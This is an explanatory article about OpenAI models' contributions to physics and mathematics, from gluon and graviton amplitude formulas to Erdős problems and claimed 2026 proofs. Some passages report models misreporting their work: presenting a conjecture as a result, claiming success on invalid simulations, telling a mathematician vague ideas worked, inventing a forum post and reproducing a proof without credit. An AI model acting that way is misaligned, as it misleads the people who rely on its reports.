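A gluon has no mass, and its spin points either along its direction of motion or against it. Physicists call these positive and negative helicity. To calculate a scattering amplitude, they draw a Feynman diagram for every way the particles could meet, merge and split. They then turn each diagram into a formula and add up the results. The simplest diagrams, like the trees in First Proof's problem 6, have no closed loops. A "tree-level" calculation uses only these diagrams and gives a first approximation to the full answer.

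The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but their sum can be very short. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a single-term formula for the case in which exactly two gluons have negative helicity, however many have positive helicity. If only one gluon has negative helicity and at least three have positive helicity, the standard result is that the tree-level amplitude is zero.

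The argument for this is mostly counting. Each gluon has a polarization vector, which describes its spin. An amplitude is a number, so every polarization vector in its formula must form a dot product with either another polarization vector or a momentum. The polarization vectors depend on a "reference spinor", which physicists can choose freely because it drops out of the final answer. When only one gluon has negative helicity, they can choose it so that the dot product of any two polarization vectors is zero. A nonzero term must then pair every polarization vector with a momentum. Momenta enter the formula only at the points where lines in the diagram meet, at most one per point, and a tree diagram for *n* gluons has at most *n* − 2 such points. Five gluons, for example, have five polarization vectors but at most three momenta, so at least two polarization vectors must pair with each other,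 and every diagram gives zero.

### The loophole

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that the clever choice isn't always available. The paper is by Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Alexandru Lupsasca of Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, David Skinner of Cambridge, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, and Kevin Weil, who signed on behalf of OpenAI.

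Physicists can rewrite the four components of a massless particle's momentum as two pairs of numbers, called spinors and written λ and λ̃. The argument that the amplitude vanishes uses the negative gluon's λ as the reference spinor. The formula for each positive gluon's polarization vector then divides by the 2 × 2 determinant formed from that gluon's λ and the negative gluon's. If the two spinors are parallel, the determinant is zero, so the argument fails and the amplitude might not vanish.

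The paper calls the gluons "half-collinear" when all their λ spinors are parallel but their λ̃ spinors are not. This can't happen in an ordinary collision, so no particle accelerator could test the result. In our spacetime, with one time dimension and three space dimensions, the two spinors of a real particle determine each other. If one set lines up, so does the other, and all the gluons fly in the same direction. The spinors are independent only if the momenta are complex numbers, or in a hypothetical spacetime with two time dimensions and two space dimensions, which physicists call Klein space.

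Self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of the theory of gluons, has a rich collection of classical solutions. Its tree-level amplitudes should contain the same information as those solutions, yet nearly all of these amplitudes appeared to be zero. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the half-collinear amplitudes may hold the missing information.

### Four gluons

After removing some standard factors, the physicists were left with a number that depends only on the λ̃ spinors. One can think of these as arrows in a plane, and conservation of momentum requires them to add up to zero. Write sg(*i*, *j*) for the sign of the 2 × 2 determinant of arrows *i* and *j*, so it is +1 if the shorter turn from *i* to *j* is to the left and −1 if it is to the right. For four gluons, with the negative one numbered 1, the amplitude is

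*A* = ½[sg(2, 3)·sg(4, 1) + sg(1, 2)·sg(3, 4)].

Suppose the first arrow is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Choosing the third arrow also fixes the fourth:

| Third arrow | Fourth arrow | sg(1, 2) | sg(2, 3) | sg(3, 4) | sg(4, 1) | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | + | + | + | + | +1 |
| (2, 1) | (−3, −2) | + | − | − | + | −1 |
| (1, 2) | (−2, −3) | + | − | + | + | 0 |

The four arrows, laid end to end, form a closed four-sided figure, and each sign gives the direction of the turn, left or right, at one corner. The amplitude is +1 if the figure is convex, −1 if it crosses itself, and 0 if it has a dent. As the arrows vary, the amplitude can change only when one of the turns switches direction.

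### From 32 terms to one formula

The four-gluon formula has two terms, the five-gluon formula has eight, and the six-gluon formula has 32 terms, each a product of four signs. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), a post by Lupsasca dated 13 February, says the human authors worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. The paper prints the six-gluon result and comments, "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

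GPT-5.2 Pro found one for a more restricted arrangement, in which one gluon comes in and all the others go out. In terms of the arrows, there has to be a straight line through the origin with arrow 1 on one side and all the other arrows on the other. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post explains who thought of this restriction. Within it, the model reduced the long expressions to short products. The six-gluon amplitude, for example, became

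*A* = (1/16) × [sg(1, 2) + sg(2, 3)] × [sg(3, 4) + sg(1, 2+3)] × [sg(4, 5) + sg(1, 2+3+4)] × [sg(5, 6) + sg(6, 1)],

where 2+3 means the sum of arrows 2 and 3. The model then proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which is equation (39) in the paper:

*A* = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × the product, for *m* from 2 to *n* − 1, of [sg(*m*, *m*+1) + sg(1, 2+…+*m*)].

Each bracket is 2, 0 or −2, so after the division the amplitude is always +1, −1 or 0. Each additional gluon adds one bracket, so the pattern isn't hard to see once the small cases are in this form. Turning the 32 terms into four brackets was probably the difficult part.

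The formula can give wrong values outside its region. Of the three examples in the table, only the dented figure satisfies the condition on the arrows, and there the formula correctly gives ¼ × (1 − 1) × (1 + 1) = 0. For the figure that crosses itself, it would also give 0, but the true value is −1. Guevara and colleagues have a method for calculating the amplitude in the general half-collinear case, but it is much longer.

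### The proof and the checks

According to OpenAI, an internal system then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, came up with the same formula, and proved it.

The published proof starts from a version of the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many particles from simpler pieces. The recursion adds up a term for every way of cutting the list of gluons into consecutive groups. A group with several gluons contributes a product of on–off switches, one for each place where the group could be split in two. The product is zero if any switch is off, and the proof shows that in this region at least one always is.

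At least one switch must be off because of an algebraic identity. Each outgoing gluon has a position on a line (the slope of its arrow) and a positive weight. The switch at each possible split is on only if two differences have opposite signs. One is the average position of the gluons on the right minus the average on the left, and the other is the position of the first gluon on the right minus that of the last on the left. Multiplying the two differences at each split and adding the products, with suitable positive weights, gives a weighted sum of the squared distances between all pairs of gluons. This sum is positive, so the differences can't have opposite signs at every split.

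Only the cutting that leaves every gluon on its own survives, and it gives a single product. Each factor depends on two signs, *s* and *t*. It equals *s* if they agree and 0 if they don't, which can be written as ½(*s* + *t*), one of the brackets in the formula.

The paper also checks the formula against rules that any such amplitude must obey. One is Steven Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes what happens as a particle's energy falls to zero. When that particle is the last gluon, the amplitude must become the amplitude for the other *n* − 1 gluons, multiplied by ½[sg(*n*−1, *n*) + sg(*n*, 1)]. Because momentum is conserved, this factor equals the last bracket in the formula, including its share of the division by 2ⁿ⁻², so removing it leaves the formula for *n* − 1 gluons. A wrong formula could pass this test, so the check against the recursion, which is equivalent to adding up the Feynman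 diagrams, is much stronger evidence.

OpenAI called the model's argument a "formal proof", apparently meaning only that it was rigorous. The paper contains an ordinary written proof and reports that the solution was checked by hand. It doesn't mention a proof assistant such as Lean, which would let a computer verify the proof.

The two accounts also differ on which system proved the formula. Guevara and colleagues credit "a new internal OpenAI model", while OpenAI credits "an internal scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2" in its post. Both could be true if the new model was a variant of GPT-5.2 running inside a scaffold. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's progress, because a scaffolded GPT-5.2 would be evidence of what a model that customers already had could do with more test-time compute, while a new model would be evidence of capabilities they couldn't yet use.

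### Gravitons

The second result is much better documented. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, show that the same loophole exists for gravitons. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), posted on 4 March, says the team gave GPT-5.2 Pro the finished gluon paper and asked it to construct the gravitational version. OpenAI (2026) also published the 110-page conversation, which contains twelve main prompts. The model reasoned for 17 to 37 minutes before each answer, about five and a half hours in total.

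The first prompt contained the whole gluon paper and an instruction for the model to make sure it understood the two technical appendices. The second set the task, with "two key changes but the manipulations are the same". It supplied the first change, the version of the Berends–Giele recursion for gravity. Gravitons, unlike gluons, have no fixed order in these calculations, so the new recursion divides them into groups in every possible way. It also squares a determinant that appears only once in the gluon version. The second change was a new list of tests for the answer. The prompt ended with "Good luck! You are a brilliant theoretical physicist."

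Several of the later prompts, such as "go ahead" and "yes please do that", were only approvals of what the model had offered to do next. But one was an instruction to verify a central step by an explicit calculation, and two others led to the final formula.

The model's first guess was wrong. It proposed adding up every tree that connects all *n* gravitons, with each link in a tree contributing a factor equal to the size of the determinant for the two gravitons it joins. The model called this a conjecture in its first answer but presented it as a result in the next. The formula passed both tests in the prompt, because it didn't depend on how the gravitons were numbered and it obeyed the soft theorem as the person had written it. But it fails for three gravitons, where conservation of momentum makes all three determinants the same size, *b*. The formula gives 3*b*², but the correct amplitude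 is *b*.

None of the prompts pointed this out. The model switched to a different formula when it did the derivation properly, and its later output described the earlier one as only a "natural guess" that doesn't hold in general. But a supervisor who had stopped at the third answer would have had a confident derivation of a false formula. The model also corrected the person's version of the soft theorem, which lacked a factor of ½ in the gluon paper's conventions, and a later prompt adopted the correction.

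### How the graviton formula came about

The correct result for one incoming graviton was still a sum over trees, but the trees now linked only the outgoing gravitons. For four outgoing gravitons, there are 16 such trees. A tree contributes to the sum only if all its links pass a sign test, and the test for each link depends on the rest of the tree.

The person then told the model to simplify the sum with the matrix-tree theorem, which turns certain sums over trees into a single determinant. The model had brought up this theorem in an earlier answer, but it now replied that the theorem didn't apply, because each link must have the same value in every tree that contains it. The model added that the theorem might work in special cases. The person asked whether a further condition would help, such as "a particular ordering" of the gravitons.

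The model found a condition that worked. Line up the outgoing gravitons by the slopes of their arrows, and suppose that exactly one of them, the last, lies above the weighted average. The sign test for a link then depends only on which side of the link this outlier is on. The trees that pass are the ones in which each of the other gravitons has exactly one link to a graviton with a higher number. Writing |*ij*| for the size of the determinant of arrows *i* and *j*, the amplitude becomes

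*M* = the product, for *i* from 1 to *n* − 2, of (|*i*,*i*+1| + … + |*i*,*n*−1|).

For four gravitons, this is (|12| + |13|) × |23|. Suppose the outgoing arrows are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 5), so the fourth arrow is (−3, −6). The slopes are 0, 1 and 5, and their average is 2, so only the third graviton lies above it. The determinants have sizes |12| = 1, |13| = 5 and |23| = 4, and the formula gives (1 + 5) × 4 = 24. The general four-graviton amplitude in the paper is

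*M* = ½(|12|·|34| + |13|·|24| + |14|·|23|) = ½(1 × 9 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 4) = 24,

so the two agree. The saving is small here, but the general five-graviton expression has 44 terms, while the new formula has three factors.

OpenAI praised the model for using "a beautiful and surprising technique", a version of the matrix-tree theorem for links with a direction. The technique is more powerful than the problem requires, because each graviton's link to a higher-numbered one can be chosen independently of the others, so multiplying out the brackets produces every allowed tree exactly once. Finding the condition that makes these choices independent was more impressive. The person had suggested looking for such a condition, and the model worked out which one.

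### From the chat to the paper

The person then asked for a complete paper in the style of the gluon paper, with any doubtful steps marked in red. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote one, then a shorter version when asked. Parts of its derivation appear almost word for word in the published paper.

The draft also contained a mistake that the model had not marked. The full amplitude includes a factor that accounts for the particles' helicities. Early in the conversation, the model had assumed that the gravity version was the square of the gluon version, and had called the details irrelevant. The draft used that assumption, so its powers are wrong for particles with a graviton's spin. The published paper has the correct powers. The mistake didn't affect the product formula, but a referee would expect the authors to catch this kind of error.

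The published paper adds a second derivation that isn't in the conversation. It builds the amplitudes one graviton at a time from the three-graviton case, using an infinite-dimensional symmetry that Roger Penrose had studied in classical gravity. It relies on extra assumptions about how smoothly the amplitude varies, but it connects the result to a larger effort to understand quantum gravity. OpenAI says the team found the connection after further work with GPT-5.2 Pro. Guevara and colleagues write that both GPT-5.2 Pro and a new internal model "played a significant role at all stages", but they don't say what the internal model did.

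The people involved may have known more than the conversation shows. A label partway through marks it as a branch of an earlier chat, so at least one other version existed. OpenAI had also announced on 13 February that GPT-5.2 had already helped extend the gluon result to gravitons. If the person who wrote these prompts had seen an answer before, the suggestion to look for a special ordering may have been less of a guess than it seems.

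OpenAI said much of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up the results. Coding agents had also given programmers more to review, but in physics the reviewers were among the few people who could have done the original calculation.

### What other physicists made of it

OpenAI's February post included comments from two physicists who were not authors of the paper. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, whom the authors thank for discussions, said he had been curious about these processes since he came across them about fifteen years earlier. He had always found the search for simple formulas "fiddly" and had long suspected computers could do it. He thought this example was "especially well-suited" to modern AI tools, and looked forward to a general-purpose tool for recognizing simple formulas.

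Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the broader claim that there was "no question" that dialogue between physicists and language models could generate fundamentally new knowledge. He called the paper "clearly journal-level research" and saw the authors' method of checking the model's work as a template for others. OpenAI chose his and Arkani-Hamed's comments for its own announcement, so they aren't a fair sample of opinion. Arkani-Hamed's is more useful for judging the model because it identifies the skill involved, which is finding a short form of a long expression. Physicists in this field often suspect that one exists, but finding it takes patience and many attempts.

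OpenAI's rival Anthropic was more critical. Its *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) accepted that the result was new and that the model had contributed something the human authors hadn't found. But it argued that the key scientific insight was knowing that the half-collinear case was worth investigating, which came from people. Edward Witten had noted in a 2003 paper that amplitudes of this kind exist only at a single point in twistor space, another mathematical description of particles' momenta. Radu Roiban, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich followed up on that work. Anthropic described the model's part as pattern recognition, and thought the paper reporting the result would have been interesting even without the short formula.

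Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down a competitor's result, but it divides the credit as the paper does, and the paper cites the same earlier work. Still, "pattern recognition" understates the proof, which took the internal system about 12 hours, and the choice of condition in the graviton calculation. The physics results show the "insight" Pachocki saw in them if insight includes seeing how to simplify a problem that someone else has set up. They are not evidence that the model could have picked this problem out of the literature.

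Anthropic raised a similar objection to OpenAI's First Proof results, including one of the strongest, the solution to problem 6. It reported that a prompt for that problem had included the advice "Try using a BSS barrier type argument". BSS stands for the barrier method's three inventors. The coloring may still have been the model's own idea, but a person seems to have suggested the method.

OpenAI said in February that the gluon paper was being submitted for publication, and in March it described the graviton paper as a preprint. It is unclear whether a journal has accepted either.

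Other researchers soon began to use the gluon result. In March, *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) extended it to a more symmetrical theory that physicists often use as a testing ground. In August, *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) reached the four-gluon amplitude in a different way, starting from a calculation in curved spacetime. The relevant part of the calculation vanishes for ordinary momenta, but in the half-collinear case it gives exactly the amplitude that Guevara and colleagues had found. This is good evidence that the loophole is real, but it doesn't test GPT-5.2's general formula, which covers any number of gluons, because people had already worked out the four-gluon case by hand.

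The result has not yet changed how specialists summarize the subject. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026) reviews the two simplified theories in which these amplitudes matter most. Noah Miller, of Princeton and the Institute for Advanced Study, was writing another paper with Guevara, so he was well placed to know about the new work. His table still lists tree-level amplitudes with one negative particle as zero, except in the three-particle case, and he goes through the standard proof that they vanish. He adds in a footnote that, according to recent work, these amplitudes are "not identically zero" and exist only for special momenta in a spacetime with two time directions.

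## What other research results did OpenAI have, and where has that work led?

Pachocki was most likely referring to a collection of case studies from November 2025 or OpenAI's laboratory experiments in biology when he mentioned "other fields." OpenAI's models had also settled several open questions, mostly small ones, in mathematics and statistics by April 2026.

### The GPT-5 case studies

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) collects about a dozen cases from mathematics, physics, biology and other sciences. Half of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI. The paper describes the new mathematical results as "modest in scope", and Pachocki later similarly described the models' ideas as minor.

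For one case, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI picked a recent paper on gradient descent, a way of finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. AI companies train neural networks with versions of it. If the function's value goes from 100 to 60, then 40, then 30, the drops are 40, 20 and 10, each smaller than the one before. The paper was about which step sizes guarantee that the drops keep shrinking. For bowl-shaped functions whose slope changes at a rate of at most *L*, the original version proved that this pattern always holds for step sizes up to 1/*L* and can fail for those above 1.75/*L*. A revised version showed that it always holds up to 1.75/*L*.

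Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the original version and asked for a better condition. After about 17 minutes, the model raised the safe limit to 1.5/*L*. Its proof puts a lower bound on one drop and an upper bound on the next, and subtracts:

this drop − next drop ≥ (1.5/*L* − step size) × (change in slope)².

If the step size is at most 1.5/*L*, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the drops never grow. Bubeck verified the proof and read the model's reasoning to make sure it hadn't looked up the revised version. He thought most experts would have needed a few days to find the proof, which is the size of task OpenAI wanted an intern to handle. But the model closed only two-thirds of the gap, and the paper had already supplied a theorem to improve and a limit on how far it could be improved.

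The main biology case came from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory. Years earlier, his group had treated human T cells, a kind of immune cell, with 2-DG, a compound that keeps cells from using glucose. They washed it out after two days and let the cells multiply for two weeks. The treated batches had many more Th17 cells, which promote inflammation, but the reason remained unclear.

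Unutmaz uploaded a figure of the results to GPT-5 Pro, which answered after 17 minutes. It pointed out that growing the cells with little glucose had a weaker effect than 2-DG, so a lack of energy couldn't be the whole explanation. 2-DG also interferes with glycosylation, the attachment of sugar chains to proteins. The model proposed that this left the cells with fewer working receptors for IL-2, a signal that normally limits Th17 cells. It suggested testing this by adding mannose, a sugar that repairs glycosylation without restoring the use of glucose.

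The lab had already tried mannose, and the effect had largely disappeared, as the model predicted. Unutmaz pointed out that his group had described the experiment in a preprint, so GPT-5 Pro may have known about it. The group must also have suspected glycosylation already, or it would have had little reason to try mannose. The link to IL-2 was new to the group, but it had not yet been tested.

Unutmaz then asked the model to predict the result of an unpublished experiment. It correctly predicted that a short dose of 2-DG would make engineered T cells better at killing cancer cells. Unutmaz thought the model's contribution deserved co-authorship. The model couldn't have taken this result from a published source, but there were only three broad possibilities (better, worse or no change), so one correct prediction is limited evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that someone without Unutmaz's expertise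 couldn't have told whether the model's explanation was important.

Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave the clearest account of what supervising GPT-5 involved. He used it to simulate how burning spreads through the fuel in a fusion capsule. In minutes it wrote a solver that he thought would have taken him a few working days. He then spent hours looking for settings at which the simulated fuel neither fizzled out nor exploded. In this search GPT-5 was "a bad designer". It returned empty or invalid results "while claiming that glory had been achieved", though it often found sophisticated repairs once he told it what looked wrong. Spears concluded that this way of working requires a very confident physicist.

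Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had a similar experience in mathematics. GPT-5 solved small, well-defined subproblems for him in seconds, and he used GPT-5 Pro to see why some of his precise ideas couldn't work. When he offered a vaguer idea, the models tended to respond that it worked and to fill in details that proved wrong on closer inspection. He had not yet seen a model make a decisive contribution to his research.

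### The automated laboratory

Effron's "GKO" seems to refer to the experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks described in OpenAI's post *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (5 February 2026). Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with machinery extracted from living cells. The machinery works in a mixture of many ingredients, and researchers have to find good recipes largely by trial and error.

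GPT-5 designed each round of recipes. Ginkgo's robots mixed them, measured how much protein they produced, and sent the data back to GPT-5, which interpreted it before designing the next round. R&D World reported 36,000 experiments in six months. The ingredients for a gram of protein had cost $698, according to SynBioBeta, and the new recipe cut this by 40% to $422. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the yield per litre also rose by 27%. People set the goal, prepared the reagents and improved the laboratory's procedures.

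The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations significant. The price applies to one glowing protein that laboratories use as a standard test, and the same recipe may work less well for other proteins. Still, this work comes closer than anything Pachocki described to the combination of insight and practical work that he wanted. It was a favorable case, because the cost in dollars per gram showed after every round whether the system was improving.

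In December 2025, OpenAI had reported a related experiment in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*. GPT-5 suggested changes to a procedure for copying DNA in bacteria, and human scientists carried them out in the lab. The changes made the procedure 79 times more efficient.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects Erdős's problems on a website, which listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. "Open" means little more than that nobody has told the site about a solution, and some of the answers were already in old papers.

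In mid-October, Kevin Weil, the OpenAI executive who later signed the gluon paper for the company, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom called the post a dramatic misrepresentation, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025), and Weil deleted it. Less than two weeks after Weil's announcement, OpenAI announced its goal of an AI research intern.

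The searches themselves were useful. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran them, describe the ten solutions in the November collection as previously published, but a keyword search would probably have missed at least two. One was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relied on earlier work in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. Another was in a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem.

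The opposite mistake, in which a model gives a known proof without naming its source, is harder to catch. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had puzzled them for years. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments and an invented post on a question-and-answer site, then produced an elegant, correct proof of half the answer. They worked out the other half themselves, then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result online nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof GPT-5 had given. Bubeck and colleagues included the episode as a cautionary tale because GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's argument without crediting him. GPT-5 Pro did find Alon's paper when someone asked in a new conversation.

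The collection also has a new solution, to Problem 848. The task is to find the largest set of numbers up to *N* such that multiplying any two of them (or one by itself) and adding 1 gives a multiple of some perfect square greater than 1. The numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25. Erdős suspected that no such set is larger. Sawhney and Sellke proved this for all sufficiently large *N* by combining an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions that three people had posted on Bloom's site.

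In January 2026, models began to solve Erdős problems with much less help. Neel Somani, for example, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 397, which concerns C(*n*), the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. The first four values are C(1) = 2, C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of some of these numbers equals a product of others, with no number used twice.

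There are infinitely many. For any whole number *a* of at least 2, let *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1. Then

C(*a*) × C(2*a* + 2) × C(*c*) = C(*a* + 1) × C(2*a*) × C(*c* + 1).

When *a* is 2, *c* is 49, and the equation becomes C(2) × C(6) × C(49) = C(3) × C(4) × C(50). The first two terms multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the left and 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the right, so the left product is 3.96 times the right. C(*n* + 1) is always 2(2*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1) times C(*n*), so C(50) is 198/50, or 3.96, times C(49), and the two sides are equal. The same rule proves the general formula in a few lines of algebra.

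As with the gluon formula, the hard part was finding the pattern. TechCrunch's *AI models are starting to crack high-level math problems* (2026) reports that the model took about 15 minutes and found a 2013 post by the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies on a similar problem, but its proof differed from Elkies's. Somani then used Aristotle, a proof-writing system from Harmonic, to turn the argument into a machine-checked proof in Lean.

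Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to decide whether the statement it proves is the one Erdős intended. This issue arose with Problem 728, on which Kevin Barreto had used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle days earlier. The problem is about whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. The original wording appeared to allow *a* to equal *n*, which makes the two expressions identical and the problem trivial. Nat Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) sets out the version that the systems proved, which excludes such cases.

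TechCrunch counted 15 problems that moved from open to solved between Christmas and mid-January, and AI was credited in 11 of them. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who tracks these attempts, thought AI was well suited to the "long tail" of obscure Erdős problems, many of which have straightforward solutions.

### A statistics theorem and FrontierMath

OpenAI's December 2025 post on GPT-5.2 featured an open question in statistics. People tend to assume that more data gives a better estimate on average, but researchers had found cases in which it doesn't. Nobody had proved that it does even for a simple bell curve with a known center and an unknown width. With the standard method of estimation and a common measure of error, the expected error after *n* observations is

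½ × [2/(*n* − 2) + ψ(*n*/2) − ln(*n*/2)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which stays close to the natural logarithm. The error is 0.82 after three observations, 0.36 after four and 0.07 after ten. The first term falls as *n* grows, but the other two together rise towards zero, so the proof has to show that the fall always outweighs the rise.

GPT-5.2 Pro proved this and extended it to many dimensions. Sellke and Steven Yin, both at OpenAI, write in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) that they gave the model no proof strategy or intermediate steps. They prompted it to develop further results, verified the proofs and wrote them up. The model had less mathematical help here than in the graviton conversation.

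FrontierMath measures this kind of ability on a larger scale. Epoch AI commissioned about 350 original problems from mathematicians and divided them into four tiers. The easiest are suitable for a strong undergraduate, while those in Tier 4 can take a specialist weeks. Every problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check, so models don't have to write proofs. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.1 scored 31% in November 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% in December, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in March 2026. Tier 4 scores rose from 12.5% for GPT-5.1 to 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

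OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI withholds some problems to test for this. When Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on 48 Tier 4 problems, the model solved 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen and 5 of the 28 it had access to, so prior access doesn't explain the score.

### What the models proved after April

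Pachocki had forecast a strong improvement within months. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. On a square grid with spacing 1/5, a point in the middle has 12 neighbors at distance 1. Four are straight along the rows and columns, and eight are three spaces one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids can give each point more such neighbors, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do essentially better.

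The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that ε can be larger than 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem*. Even for a trillion points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.5, so this is a result about enormous numbers of points. The model used known methods, but most experts had been trying to prove Erdős right, and the counterexample required a long construction with no early sign that it would succeed. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

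Outside mathematicians studied the proof before the announcement. Gowers, who six months earlier had seen no decisive contribution from a model, called it a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt, who had complained about the pages of garbage from First Proof, said this was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Both comments appear in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

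OpenAI published ten more results in August. On 8 September it released a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

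On 18 October, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 to describe how waves focus. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but according to the conjecture it can't stay that way for long, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction, for all dimensions. People had proved it only up to three dimensions. According to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

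The same release disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposed a limit on how fast any program could solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of computer science papers had assumed it was true.

A November result concerned multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, a basic operation in most computing, including AI. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. OpenAI says it has proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For tables with 10,000 rows, this reduces a trillion steps to a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can cancel the advantage in practice.

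On 4 December, an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. The points of an exotic sphere can be matched continuously but not smoothly with those of the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes the six papers.

| Result | Announced | Role of people and AI | How it was checked |
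|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | May 2026 | Autonomous, according to Litt | Outside mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | Mathematicians and models together | Lean |
| Local smoothing | October 2026 | Model wrote the proof and its Lean version | Lean |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 2026 | AI-generated disproof; outside experts then led its study | Lean |
| Exponent of 9/4 | November 2026 | AI-generated proof | Lean for the exponent; outsiders re-proved the faster method |
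| Exotic spheres | December 2026 | Internal model | Lean for the main result |

People had posed all of these problems, most of them decades earlier, so the models didn't have to find a question worth answering. The later results also came from newer systems than those Pachocki had in March, so they support his forecast of rapid improvement more than his description of what OpenAI already had.

### The mathematicians' objection

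Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its signatories included Martin Hairer, one of the First Proof organizers. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

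In their view, a famous problem is useful because solving it has usually taken new ideas. Mathematicians then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student can learn them from a textbook. If a company announces many solutions in quick succession, there may be no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. Students also learn by struggling with problems that a machine could now answer for them. The medallists feared that mass-produced true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

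The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). But Gowers declined to sign it and explained why on his blog. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would not hold up over time. He pointed out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, as well as arguments thousands of pages long that no individual could fully absorb. He wrote that interpreting an AI proof might take a whole community of mathematicians, but that the same is true of some human proofs.

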